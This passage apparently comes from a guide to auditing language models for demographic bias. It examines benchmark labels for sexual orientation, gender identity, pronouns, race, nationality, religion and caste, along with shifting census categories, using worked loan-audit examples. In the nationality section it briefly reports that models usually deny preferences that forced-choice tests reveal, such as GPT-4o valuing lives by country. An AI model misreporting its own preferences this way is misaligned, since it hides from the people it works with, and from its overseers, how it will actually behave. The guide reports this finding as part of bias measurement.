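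The stereotypes came from the survey, so the set covers some that outside researchers might have missed. But people who answer such a survey don't represent everyone, and the set includes only stereotypes that fit one of the templates.

The comparison words for orientation labels such as "gay", "bisexual" and "asexual" are "straight" and "heterosexual". For "transgender" and "nonbinary" they are "cis" and "cisgender", and for the umbrella labels "LGBTQ" and "queer" they are all four.

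Beuk and Spanakis (2026) adapted the set to Dutch in *WinoQueer-NL*. They asked 43 LGBTQ+ Dutch speakers to judge whether the stereotypes were familiar in the Netherlands. They kept 145 of the 171 translated stereotypes and added 22 more, such as having blue hair, based on the respondents' suggestions. The Dutch set has 42,906 sentence pairs.

As in CrowS-Pairs, the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so 50 means no overall preference. It counts only the words that the two sentences share. For Daniel, the calculation includes the probability of "confused" but not that of "gay" or "straight", which would favour whichever word was more common. The researchers tested 13 models, with these results:

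| Label | Share of pairs | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 4% | 79 | 38–98 |
| Transgender | 9% | 74 | 24–97 |
| Pansexual | 4% | 60 | 37–88 |
| Bisexual | 12% | 59 | 43–79 |
| Lesbian | 5% | 55 | 29–78 |
| Asexual | 7% | 51 | 25–71 |
| LGBTQ | 26% | 46 | 21–80 |
| Queer | 22% | 40 | 12–65 |
| Gay | 10% | 37 | 6–66 |

The average score over all pairs is 50.5, which is close to neutral, but the scores behind it differ widely. XLM-RoBERTa Base, for example, scored 37 overall and 90 for "transgender". The 50.5 average also depends on how the labels are weighted. Giving each of the nine labels equal weight raises it to 55.6. Leaving out the two umbrella labels, which account for almost half the pairs, raises it to 59.2.

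The two gender identity labels average 76 and the five orientation labels 52. This supports reporting them separately, but it doesn't show that the models are more biased about gender identity. The comparison word is "cis" for gender identity and "hetero" for orientation, and "cis" is much rarer in everyday Dutch, so part of the 24-point gap could come from how models handle that word. To test this, an auditor could compare the same labels with several majority terms and with a sentence that doesn't mention gender identity.

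Beuk and Spanakis give a similar warning about low scores. Leaving the identity words out of the calculation doesn't fully remove the effect of their frequency, because the model still uses them to predict the rest of the sentence. The score of 6 for "gay" in Llama-3.2-1B might mean that the model has few negative associations with gay people, that it links the stereotypes with straight people, or that "hetero" is an unusual word in those sentences. They therefore set no threshold for a fair model.

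WinoQueer-NL pairs "gay" only with male and non-binary names, and "lesbian" only with female and non-binary names, so names may also account for part of any difference between the two labels' scores. "Transgender" and "non-binary" appear with all the names, so the choice of names can't explain their high scores.

The English models in the original study had a higher average, 66.5, and a much smaller gap between the highest and lowest labels (about 16 points, compared with 42). The two studies used different models, names and stereotypes, so they can't show whether Dutch-language models treat LGBTQ+ people better. The choice of stereotypes probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the 22 new Dutch ones alone produced broadly the same pattern.

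### PRIDE's additional labels

Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, extended the English set with short and colloquial labels, such as "enby" for non-binary and "ace" for asexual, and with identities it had left out, such as "demisexual". They then split it into 21,868 sentences about gender identity and 89,999 about sexual orientation. (These add up to 111,867, slightly more than the total of 111,685 that the paper gives.)

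The split makes the results easier to interpret, but two labels fit it poorly. "Intersex" is in the gender identity group although it describes sex characteristics. The sentences contrast it with "cis" and "cisgender", but these groups overlap because an intersex person can also be cisgender. "Queer" is only in the orientation group, although many people use it to describe their gender.

Short forms often scored very differently from the full words. In Gemma 7B, "pansexual" scored 94 and "pan" 20, while "demisexual" scored nearly 100 and "demi" 27, probably because "pan" and "demi" have other meanings. Averaging the scores for "pansexual" and "pan" would hide most of the bias measured with the full word. Smith and colleagues found that in BlenderBot 2.0, 82% of pairs of labels on the sexual orientation axis differed significantly in perplexity, more than on any other axis, and "pan" was among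 the least probable labels.

Menke and Hagendorff used the extended set to test whether extra training on news articles about LGBTQ+ people reduces bias. Llama 3 8B's overall gender identity score fell from 75 to 59, but its score for "transgender" rose from 81 to 85, which the overall score does not show. Gemma's score for "non-binary" fell from 95 to 14, which is nearly as far from neutral as before, in the opposite direction. Its overall score, which fell from 75 to 21, also shows this over-correction.

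PRIDE's explanation of the scale is also confusing. It describes a high score as a preference for the sentence with the majority term, such as "straight", whereas in WinoQueer a high score means a preference for the stereotype about queer people. Anyone comparing scores from the two should first check which sentence the code counts.

### Labels inside other labels

"LGBTQ" and "gay" are nested labels, because one includes the other. Treating them as separate groups counts some people twice. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, provide a clear example. They asked four models to write profiles of people and recorded each person's sexual orientation. For GPT-4o mini, the results for prompts with men's and women's names were:

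| Names in the prompts | Heterosexual | LGBTQ | Homosexual | Bisexual | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 7.0% | 93.0% | 60.0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Women's | 10.6% | 89.4% | 0% | 89.4% | 0% |

The men's row adds up to 193% because the "LGBTQ" column is the sum of "homosexual" and "bisexual". Despite the T in its name, the column contains no information about transgender people, since being transgender is not a sexual orientation.

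Men and women have similar LGBTQ rates, 93% and 89%, but the 500 profiles with women's names include no lesbians. An audit that recorded only the umbrella label "LGBTQ" would have missed this. The pattern does not hold for every model, as Command R+ described 81% of the women as homosexual.

An umbrella label is still worth testing when people use it for themselves. Of the 43 respondents to the Dutch survey, 15 identified as queer, and 10 of those also chose another identity. An auditor can test "queer" as a separate label and report its result beside those for "gay" and "bisexual", without adding it to their total.

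### Testing pronouns

Pronouns are another way to signal gender. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models with 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they", and eight newer or rarer sets such as "xe/xem" and "thon", known as neopronouns. The index is the average of seven scores, multiplied by 100:

- whether the model continues to use the pronoun in the prompt
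- whether changing the pronoun changes the sentiment of the output
- whether it changes the toxicity
- whether it changes the meaning
- which pronouns the model chooses for people with stereotypical traits or hobbies
- which pronouns it chooses for people in various occupations
- whether its accuracy on maths problems depends on the pronoun in the question

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 were among the top models, while GPT-2, Vicuna and Llama 2 did poorly. In maths, the stronger models were about equally accurate with every pronoun. The gap was clearest when the prompt didn't indicate a gender and models chose the pronoun themselves, as none of them used a neopronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, used "she" for 72% of people described by occupation, "he" for 26% and "they" for 2%.

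The formulas behind the index have some odd effects. The score for pronoun recognition is

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the model's average accuracy over the 11 sets and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the accuracy varies. A model that is right 90% of the time for "he", "she" and "they" and 40% of the time for each neopronoun scores 0.71. A model that is right only 20% of the time for every set has no variation and scores a perfect 1. The second model is worse for everyone. Auditors should therefore report the accuracy for each pronoun next to the score.

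The scores for traits and occupations compare the model's choices with an equal split among all the pronouns except "they". That leaves ten pronoun sets, and a model that uses "he" and "she" equally and never uses a neopronoun scores 0.60. For a perfect score, the model would have to use "thon" as often as "she", which is far from how people write. Equal use is a reasonable target for "he" and "she" in a test of occupational stereotypes, but it's hard to justify for all ten sets.

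Counting a missing pronoun as an error is also questionable, because repeating a person's name may be awkward but doesn't misgender them. Gemini 1.5 Pro had low accuracy partly because nearly half its answers contained no pronoun.

Pronouns also don't reliably indicate gender identity. Most transgender women use "she", so a test that varies only pronouns can't separate them from cisgender women. Some non-binary people use "he" or "she". GIFI measures how models handle pronouns, so an audit of bias against transgender people needs explicit gender identity labels as well.

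### "Homosexual", "transsexual" and "queer"

Some labels for the same group differ in tone because their use has changed. Doctors long used "homosexual" to describe what they classified as an illness, and many gay people now find the word cold or hostile. Some people still call themselves "transsexual", especially if they have had medical treatment, but others consider the word outdated. "Queer" was a common insult before activists reclaimed it, and some older people still dislike it.

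The wording can affect people's answers. In a CBS News and *New York Times* poll in February 2010, 59% of Americans supported letting "homosexuals" serve in the military, while 70% supported letting "gay men and lesbians" do so. PRIDE allows a similar comparison for models. Before any extra training, the scores were:

| Model | "homosexual" | "gay" | "homo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80 | 74 | 64 |
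| Mistral 7B | 96 | 97 | 46 |
| Gemma 7B | 82 | 73 | 50 |

"Homosexual" scored 7 to 10 points higher than "gay" in two models and about the same in the third. This is modest evidence that the older word attracts more stereotypes. The paper's text gives the highest score, 96.89, to "homosexual", but its table lists that score under "gay", so someone who reads only the text would overestimate the difference.

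An offensive label doesn't always produce a high bias score. "Homo" is usually an insult in English but had the lowest score in every model. The word also appears in "Homo sapiens", which may weaken its link with gay people.

PRIDE treats "transsexual" as one of the identities that "trans*" covers and doesn't test it separately. The bank could measure the effect of the older word by comparing "a transsexual woman" with "a transgender woman" in the same loan template. A difference would suggest that the wording caused it, although the two words don't always describe the same people.

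### Official records since 2025

Governments disagree about which of these characteristics to record, and their rules have changed recently. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that defines sex as an immutable biological classification, either male or female, and excludes gender identity from the definition. It tells federal agencies not to ask about gender identity and to offer only male and female on forms that ask for sex. Several federal surveys have since dropped their gender identity questions. The State Department stopped issuing passports with an X marker, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed it to apply the new policy while a lawsuit continued.

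The order's stated aim is to protect women, including their access to single-sex spaces, and it presents a biological definition as necessary for accurate policy. Critics reply that the government can't detect discrimination or poor health among transgender people if it doesn't count them, and that two options don't describe all intersex people. In 2022 the US National Academies had recommended separate questions about sex assigned at birth and current gender.

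In Britain, a government-commissioned review by the sociologist Alice Sullivan, published in March 2025, found that public bodies often mixed up sex and gender identity. She recommended that they record biological sex by default and, where they need it, ask about gender identity in a separate question. One of her concerns was that patients who change the gender on their health records may not be invited to the right cancer screening. Critics objected that requiring people to give their birth sex can reveal that they are transgender and invade their privacy.

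In April 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex. The court reasoned that other readings would make parts of the Act incoherent, such as those on pregnancy. The Act still protects transgender people under "gender reassignment". A transgender woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman.

These rules matter most for audits that use records of real people. New York City's hiring audits use the categories of the federal EEO-1 form. Employers could once report non-binary staff in a comments field on that form, but the data collection that opened in May 2025 removed this option. An auditor who follows the form can compare men with women but can't measure bias against transgender or non-binary applicants.

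Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and ten people in each group are transgender. A tool rejects all the transgender applicants and selects half of everyone else. It selects 495 men and 495 women, so the impact ratio is 1.00 and the tool appears fair. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that firing someone for being transgender is illegal sex discrimination, so comparing only men and women can miss a kind of bias that the law covers.

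Separate questions about sex and gender identity, as Sullivan recommends, would let an auditor compare all these groups, but the transgender groups are small. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 262,000 people, or 0.5% of those aged 16 and over, said that their gender identity differed from their sex registered at birth. At that rate, 2,000 job applicants would include about ten transgender people, too few for a precise result. The census figure is itself uncertain, because some people with limited English may have misunderstood the question, and the statistics lost their official accreditation in 2024.

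Recorded sex may also differ from the sex a model infers. A hiring tool usually receives a name and a work history, not a birth certificate. If it rejects a transgender woman because it infers that she is a woman, an audit that uses recorded biological sex counts her among the rejected men and so understates bias against women. To measure how the tool treats people it infers to be women, an auditor has to group applicants by the information in their applications.

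An audit that varies labels avoids most of these limits because the auditor writes the applicants' descriptions. The bank can test "a transgender woman" thousands of times, regardless of which options government forms offer. To learn how many real customers the bias affects, it also needs the population figures that the US government has largely stopped collecting.

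## Race, ethnicity, nationality and religion

An auditor can list race, ethnicity, nationality and religion as four separate axes. Roughly, race groups people by appearance and ancestry, ethnicity by shared descent, language or culture, nationality by citizenship or country of origin, and religion by faith. Many everyday labels belong to several of these axes at once:

| Label | As a race | As an ethnicity | As a nationality | As a religion |
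|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | White in the 2020 US census | People of Arabic language or descent | Citizens of about 20 countries | None, though many people assume Islam |
| Jewish | A race under one US civil rights law | People of Jewish descent | None, though some people confuse it with Israeli | Judaism |
| Indian | Asian in the 2020 US census | Hundreds of groups, and an older name for Native Americans | Citizens of India | None, though many people assume Hinduism |
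| Hispanic | Any race in the 2020 US census | People with roots in Spanish-speaking countries | Citizens of about 20 countries | None, though many people assume Catholicism |

The law in the second row dates from 1866. In 1987 the US Supreme Court let an Arab professor and a synagogue sue under it for racial discrimination, because the Congress that passed it had thought of Arabs and Jews as races.

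Categories also change over time and between countries. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe how the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, a man from Punjab, in 1923. The court accepted that he was Caucasian but ruled that he was not white. Benthall and Haynes also note that a Latin American of European ancestry may become "Hispanic" only after moving to the United States.

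In the loan audit, "an Indian applicant" could be a citizen of India, an American whose grandparents came from Delhi or, in older usage, a Native American. If the model approves this applicant less often than "a white applicant", the auditor can't tell whether race or foreign citizenship caused the difference. Majumdar and colleagues count "Arab" as race and "Chinese" as nationality. Rules like these determine which category a result is reported under, but they don't resolve this ambiguity.

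### Census categories and the 2024 revision

American race categories come from a standard that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for all federal statistics. The 1977 version had five groups. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton et al., 2020) cites research on how that version spread from federal agencies to companies and schools. A 1997 revision gave Pacific Islanders their own category, let people choose more than one race and made "Hispanic" an ethnicity, with its own question on forms. The 2020 census followed the 1997 version, and HolisticBias followed the census, so HolisticBias puts "Middle Eastern" in its "white" bucket.

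This placement can distort two results at once. Suppose the white bucket contains "white", "Caucasian", "European" and "Middle Eastern", and the bank's model approves the first three 82% of the time and the fourth 70% of the time. The bucket's average is

(82 + 82 + 82 + 70) / 4 = 79%

The average hides the 12-point gap for Middle Eastern applicants. It also lowers the comparison group's measured approval rate, so if the model approves Black applicants 76% of the time, their measured gap shrinks from 6 points to 3.

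In March 2024 OMB revised the standard again. The revision uses a single question about race and ethnicity that allows several answers, and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category (NT Lakis, *OMB delays agencies race and ethnicity action plans to March 2027*). The two questions it replaces suited Hispanic people badly; in 2020, about four in ten of them chose only "some other race".

Some audits already resemble the new format. Tamkin and colleagues use white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American as alternatives for a single slot. But the slot holds only one label, so no applicant in their audit is both Black and Hispanic, while a person filling in the new form could tick both boxes.

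The boundaries of the new Middle Eastern or North African category are also uncertain. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives 2024 estimates ranging from 3.1 million people, counting only stated ancestry, to 5.2 million, counting birthplace, language, family and race as well. The category includes Iranians, most of whom are not Arab, and Israelis, so "Arab" and "Middle Eastern" are different labels and an auditor should test both.

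It is unclear whether the revision will ever take full effect. OMB (2025) kept the standard in force but moved the compliance deadline from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. In September 2026, the Trump administration proposed a rule that would prohibit the census from collecting any data on race and ethnicity, as KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) describes. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 public comments on the proposal.

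For now, government surveys count people of Middle Eastern origin as white, but auditors don't have to. The simplest precaution is to keep separate results for each label, so that anyone can regroup the labels when the official categories change.

### Race as a fixed variable

Hanna and colleagues object to more than the choice of categories. They argue that research on fair algorithms treats race as a fixed attribute with a handful of values, when it is a product of history and institutions. They also argue that it treats the groups as interchangeable. One common definition of fairness, demographic parity, shows what they mean:

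P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The equation gives the same result when groups A and B are swapped, so it doesn't reflect whether one group was shut out of mortgages for generations while the other was not. In the loan audit, equal approval rates for Black and white applicants who each earn $50,000 don't explain why fewer Black Americans earn that much. This omission doesn't make the measured gap wrong, but it limits what an auditor can conclude from finding no gap.

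Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to ask who assigned the categories. Their example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, which started the best-known debate in the field. The data on each defendant's race came from a Florida sheriff's office. Jeff Larson, a journalist who worked on the analysis, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had classified people.

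The answer matters because "race" can refer to several different measurements. Hanna and colleagues adapt a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth, which includes:

| Dimension | Typical measurement | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | The box a person ticks on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement | Discrimination, segregation |
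| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, treatment by courts |

The race a person reports can differ from the race others observe. Medical records and death certificates, for instance, don't always match self-reported race. A label in a prompt is closest to the race a person selects on a form, while much discrimination depends on observed race. Names and dialect are closer to what a lender or employer would observe.

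Some scholars consider it incoherent to imagine two people who are identical except for race, because race affects schooling, wealth and where people live. One reply treats race as a "bundle of sticks", or components, some of which a researcher can change separately. A label audit changes only one component, the word in the prompt. It can show that a model reacts to the word "Black", which is narrower than showing the effect of being Black.

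### Using racial categories or ignoring them

Benthall and Haynes argue that racial categories in the United States have always ranked people, so a system that uses them, even to make outcomes fairer, helps to keep them in place. But they also argue that a system that ignores race learns from an unequal society and reproduces the inequality. COMPAS did not use race as an input, yet its errors differed by race.

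They propose letting a program find the groups. It would look for patterns of segregation in data on where people live and whom they know, along with their appearance, class and ancestry, and then apply fairness rules to the groups it finds. These groups would adapt to local conditions and need no official race labels.

Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but doubt that the new groups would solve it. People still suffer discrimination because of the race others see in them, and groups based on housing segregation may not fit bias in courts or hiring. They also expect people to interpret the new groups as races, as many customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results. The groups would also be hard to use in a label audit, because a model can't be expected to react to "an applicant from cluster 7" in a prompt as it would to a real group.

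In practice, an auditor can't find a disparity without categories. Suppose 80% of a bank's applicants are white and 20% are Black, and its model approves 82% of the white applicants and 62% of the Black applicants. The overall approval rate is 78%, the same as if the model approved 78% of each group, so the auditor has to break the results down by race to find the 20-point gap.

*Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports a warning by the writer Paul Starr that without census data on race, birth, death and disease rates for each group would lose reliable denominators. Starr also discusses a proposal to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff. These reports cover roughly 50 million workers, and New York City's hiring audits use their categories.

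The objection to using categories is weaker for an audit with invented applicants than for a system that classifies customers, because the audit puts no real person in a category. It still applies to some extent, because other researchers copy published label sets. Benthall and Haynes recommend recording who made each racial classification, when and under what circumstances, and a label set can include this in one extra column.

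Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers published from 2018 to 2020 at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Few papers described how their racial categories were chosen, and fewer justified the choice. Some used inconsistent ideas of race within a single analysis. The categories often followed the law, but common practice in computer science influenced them just as much.

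### The same name for different people

Datasets that use the same racial categories may still sort people differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with four collections of photographs of faces labeled Black, white, Asian or South Asian. They trained a program on each collection to assign race the way that collection does, then showed all four programs the same faces.

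The program trained on one collection, BFW, matched the labels on 90% of the BFW faces it had not been trained on, but only 72% of faces from the other three collections. Khan and Fu measured agreement among the programs using a version of kappa for more than two raters, which corrects for chance agreement. Agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78) and Asian (0.73), and lower for South Asian (0.65) and white (0.62).

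High agreement might just mean that the collections share a narrow stereotype. To check, the researchers gathered photographs of two ethnic groups from each region:

| Region | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
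| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

With only 27 to 49 photographs per group, the exact scores are rough, but the gaps within each region are large. Khan and Fu argue that the programs did not disagree simply because they had seen too few varied faces. When they split each collection into three and trained a program on each part, programs from the same collection usually agreed with one another more than programs from different collections did, despite having a third of the data. The average improvement in agreement was modest, at 3% to 9%, and one of the four collections was an exception.

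A language model's stereotype of a broad group can reflect only some of the people in it. If a model associates "an Asian applicant" mainly with Chinese or Korean people, a result for "Asian" may not hold for Filipinos. In Britain, the word usually suggests someone of South Asian descent. Testing "Filipino", "Korean" and "Bengali" alongside "Asian" would show whether results for the broad label hold for each of these groups.

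### Black and African American, Latino and Latinx

Auditors can also err by treating two labels as equivalent. The census category is "Black or African American", but a Jamaican or Nigerian immigrant may be Black without being African American. Brazilians are usually Latino but not Hispanic, and Spaniards are Hispanic but not usually Latino. "Latinx" is a gender-neutral form of "Latino" and is far less common.

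Hall, Phillips and Townsend (2015) compared the labels "Black" and "African American" in *A rose by any other name?* White participants thought a man had lower social status when the researchers described him as Black rather than African American. They also viewed a criminal suspect more negatively under the label "Black". The researchers also found that American newspaper reports of crimes had a more negative tone when they used "Black".

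The experiments concern people, but the newspaper finding is relevant to language models, which learn from such text. An audit that uses "Black" and one that uses "African American" could get different results from the same model because of the wording. The bank can measure this effect by running both labels in the same template. It can also run "white" and "European American" to check whether the longer, more formal label has an effect of its own. It can compare "Latino" and "Latinx" in the same way, but "Latino" also implies a man, so a fair comparison has to state the applicant's gender in both prompts.

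### Choosing nationalities and religions

Besides the United States, HolisticBias includes ten immigrant-sending countries, all in Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean. The list has no African, European or Middle Eastern nationalities. It also omits Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, the four most populous countries after India, China and the United States.

Such a list may miss the nationalities that a model treats worst. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, had GPT-2 write stories about people from different countries. The stories were more negative about people from countries with fewer internet users, many of which send relatively few migrants to the United States. GPT-2 is long obsolete, so the finding is best treated as a reason to include such countries in a new test.

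The size of a nationality gap also depends on the task. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes, including the survival of different numbers of people from different countries. They calculated from its choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Models usually deny having such preferences when asked directly. Because the test forced a choice between two options each time, the ratio doesn't show how the model would treat an American or Japanese loan applicant.

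**Hyphenated labels.** "Korean" can refer to citizenship or descent, while "Korean-American" describes an American of Korean descent. The difference matters in an audit of loan decisions because US lending rules allow a bank to consider an applicant's immigration status but not national origin. If a model approves "a Korean applicant" less often than "an American applicant", it might be responding to possible immigration status. That explanation is less likely for a gap between "a Korean-American applicant" and "an American applicant".

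A clearer test would state citizenship and origin separately, comparing "a US citizen born in Korea" with "a US citizen born in Canada". The hyphenated form is still worth including because people use it, but some versions of it are rare. "Canadian-American" is much less common than "Korean-American", so a gap in results between the two could partly reflect how often each phrase appears in the model's training data.

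The US census has no list of religions to copy, because federal law forbids it to make anyone answer a question about religion. The census of England and Wales has a voluntary question with boxes for Christian, Buddhist, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and Sikh, as well as "no religion" and a space for others. This is a usable starting list, but it has one box for all Christians, so an audit in Northern Ireland would have to separate Catholics from Protestants. British courts have also recognised Jews and Sikhs as ethnic groups, so a British bank would need to report a gap for "a Sikh applicant" under both race and religion.

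### Caste and other regional categories

American race categories would put nearly everyone in India in the same group, so an audit there needs to include caste, a hereditary ranking of social groups. Brahmins are traditionally at the top and Dalits, whom other Hindus long treated as untouchable, at the bottom. India's constitution bans discrimination based on caste, as well as religion, race, sex and place of birth.

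Several benchmarks cover caste. IndiBias (Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) has 800 sentence pairs in English and Hindi on seven axes, including caste, religion and region. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) built Indian-BhED, in which a model chooses between a stereotype and its reverse. GPT-2, its larger version and GPT-3.5 chose the stereotype in 63% to 79% of the caste sentences and 69% to 72% of the religion sentences.

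In October 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported a test based on the same dataset, in which GPT-5 completed sentences with "Brahmin" or "Dalit". It still chose the stereotypical answer in 80 of 105 cases (76%), such as "Brahmin" for a clever man and "Dalit" for a sewage cleaner. GPT-5 hardly ever refused to complete a sentence, whereas the older GPT-4o had refused 42% of them. An audit that scored only completed answers would miss the difference in refusals.

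Audits in other countries need different demographic categories. KoBBQ (Jin and colleagues, 2024), a Korean version of BBQ with 76,048 questions in 12 categories, adds the region of Korea a person comes from, family structure, educational background and political orientation. A direct translation of BBQ would have left these out and tested Korean models on American stereotypes.

Regional categories also have subdivisions, and "Dalit", for example, covers many separate castes. Indian law uses the term "Scheduled Castes", which excludes Dalits who are Muslim or Christian. An auditor who substitutes one label for the other therefore changes the religious make-up of the group as well as the tone of the label.

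### When a model fills in the other axes

A prompt that names someone's ethnicity may lead a model to assume a religion or nationality too. Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some incidental evidence of this in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*. They studied second-order bias, which they define as bias in how a model judges biased text. They gave eight models, some in two versions, 2,457 texts that attack or stereotype a group. They asked each model to describe a person who would find the text acceptable and, in a second task, a person who would not.

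The model could fill in ten characteristics, with separate entries for race, ethnicity, nationality and religion. Since the prompt contained no information about any such person, the right answer was always "Unknown". The score is

score = share of answers that describe someone × average number of characteristics in those answers

In the first task, GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning described someone 83% of the time and filled in 6.4 characteristics on average, which gives a score of 5.3. The reasoning version of OLMo 3.1 scored 0.02. Reminding the models that "Unknown" was a valid answer lowered most scores, though rarely to zero.

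The models often gave labels from a different axis than the target's. When asked who would reject a text attacking Arabs, both versions of GPT-5.1 answered "Muslim" more often than "Arab". For texts about Jewish people, the five most common answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning included "Judaism", "white", "American" and "Israeli". Mothilal and colleagues don't analyse these answers as a mixing of axes, and there are other possible explanations. Some texts about Arabs may mention Islam, and about 12% of all the texts have a second target. A model that writes "Arab" under ethnicity and "Muslim" under religion has also kept the two axes separate, though it had no reason to assume the religion.

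The study's own word lists mix the axes as well. To calculate how often a model said that a text would be acceptable to the very group it attacks, the researchers listed the words that counted as naming that group:

| Target | Words that count | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | "Muslim", "Islam" | 44% |
| Jewish people | "Jew", "Jewish" | 39% |
| Mexicans | "Mexican", "Hispanic", "Latino", "Latina", "Latinx" | 19% |
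| Arabs | "Arab", "Middle Eastern" | 13% |
| Immigrants | "immigrant", "immigrants" | 1% |

The lists of matching terms include an ethnicity for Mexicans but no religion for Arabs, and "Islam" for Muslims but not "Judaism" for Jewish people. The researchers explain the figure for immigrants by noting that models often named a specific immigrant group instead. The ranking therefore depends partly on which terms are listed. The researchers' words for the dominant group have a similar problem. For texts about Black people, these are "White" and "American", although Black Americans are American too.

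An auditor can separate such assumptions by stating both characteristics. Lebanon and Albania both have large Muslim and Christian communities, so all four combinations are realistic. Suppose the bank's model gives these approval rates:

| Applicant | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| Albanian-American | 82% | 75% |
| Lebanese-American | 80% | 73% |

Religion accounts for a 7-point gap and origin for a 2-point gap. If the prompts gave only the origin, and the model assumed that the Albanian applicant was Christian and the Lebanese applicant Muslim, the audit would report a 9-point gap as ethnic bias. Adding "a Lebanese-American applicant" with no stated religion shows which religion the model assumes. A rate near 73% would suggest that it treats the applicant as a Muslim, and a rate near 80% as a Christian.

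## Outdated, disputed and translated terms

A draft list with labels for every axis still needs a review of its wording. Some terms will be out of date, some will offend the people they describe, and some will change meaning in another language. The auditor has four options for each term:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example from HolisticBias |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Members of the group accept the term and people use it | "who uses a wheelchair" |
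| Tag | People still use the term, but members of the group dislike it or disagree about it | "handicapped", "Latinx" |
| Replace | The term is a poor name for the group | "Arabic", which usually describes a language |
| Drop | The term names no group that matters to the audit | "stinky" |

Replacing a term takes some care. HolisticBias contains "Arabic" but not "Arab", so an auditor who only deleted the disliked "Arabic" would leave Arabs with no label except "Middle Eastern". A replacement can also be as unpopular as the original. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) changed "neurodiverse" to "neurodivergent" when preparing part of the list for translation, although the HolisticBias reviewers had marked both as dispreferred.

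### The HolisticBias tags

Smith and colleagues tag 44 entries as "dispreferred", most of them on the ability axis. They tag five terms that people disagree about as "polarizing": "Latinx", "Latine", "dreadlocked", "frizzy-haired" and "kinky-haired".

Tagged terms such as "handicapped" stay in the list because people still type them and they appear in models' training data, so an auditor needs to know whether a model responds badly to them. Smith and colleagues exclude outright slurs because blocklists and other filters can catch those more easily. That is reasonable for a chatbot with a filter, but a model that processes loan applications may not have one. A blocklist also treats insults and reclaimed words the same way. Slurs are also hard to distinguish from merely ugly words, and the list includes "trailer trash", "junkie" and "hermaphrodite".

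Reviewers disagreed about some terms, but the published list doesn't include vote counts, so a reader can't tell whether reviewers rejected "dyslexic" unanimously or by one vote. An auditor who runs a new review should publish the vote counts.

Whether a term is acceptable also depends on who uses it. Some terms are preferred within a group but offensive from outsiders, and a single tag can't record that difference. The speaker varies between templates. In "Hi! I'm a [label]", users describe themselves, while in the invented loan template someone else describes the applicant. An auditor can test a disputed term in both kinds of template and report the results separately.

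The biggest problem is that reviewers checked only about 144 of the 594 terms. Unreviewed terms carry no tag, and neither do terms that passed review, so software that reads only the tags would treat "homosexual" and "blind" as equally acceptable. An auditor who deleted every dispreferred term would remove "wheelchair-user" and "with autism" but keep "hermaphrodite" and "junkie". A third tag, "not reviewed", would prevent this mistake.

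### Two lists for two questions

An audit can ask how a model treats a group when the prompt uses accepted words. It can also ask how the model reacts to a stigmatising word. Both questions are worth asking, but they need separate lists. Suppose the bank's model gives these approval rates:

| Label | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| "a nondisabled applicant" (comparison group) | 82% |
| "a disabled applicant" | 83% |
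| "an applicant who uses a wheelchair" | 81% |
| "a handicapped applicant" | 72% |
| "a wheelchair-bound applicant" | 70% |

Pooling the four disability labels gives

(83 + 81 + 72 + 70) / 4 = 76.5%

and a gap of −5.5 points, which looks like bias against disabled people. But the two accepted labels average 82%, the same as the comparison group. The two stigmatising labels average 71%, so the whole gap comes from them.

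The size of the pooled gap depends on the mix of words:

pooled gap = share of accepted labels × their gap + share of stigmatising labels × their gap

The same model would show a gap of −2.75 points if one label in four were stigmatising and −8.25 points if three in four were. Pooling the labels can also hide a bias. If a model had learned to respond more cautiously to the word "handicapped" and approved those applicants more often, the extra approvals could cancel out a real gap under the accepted labels.

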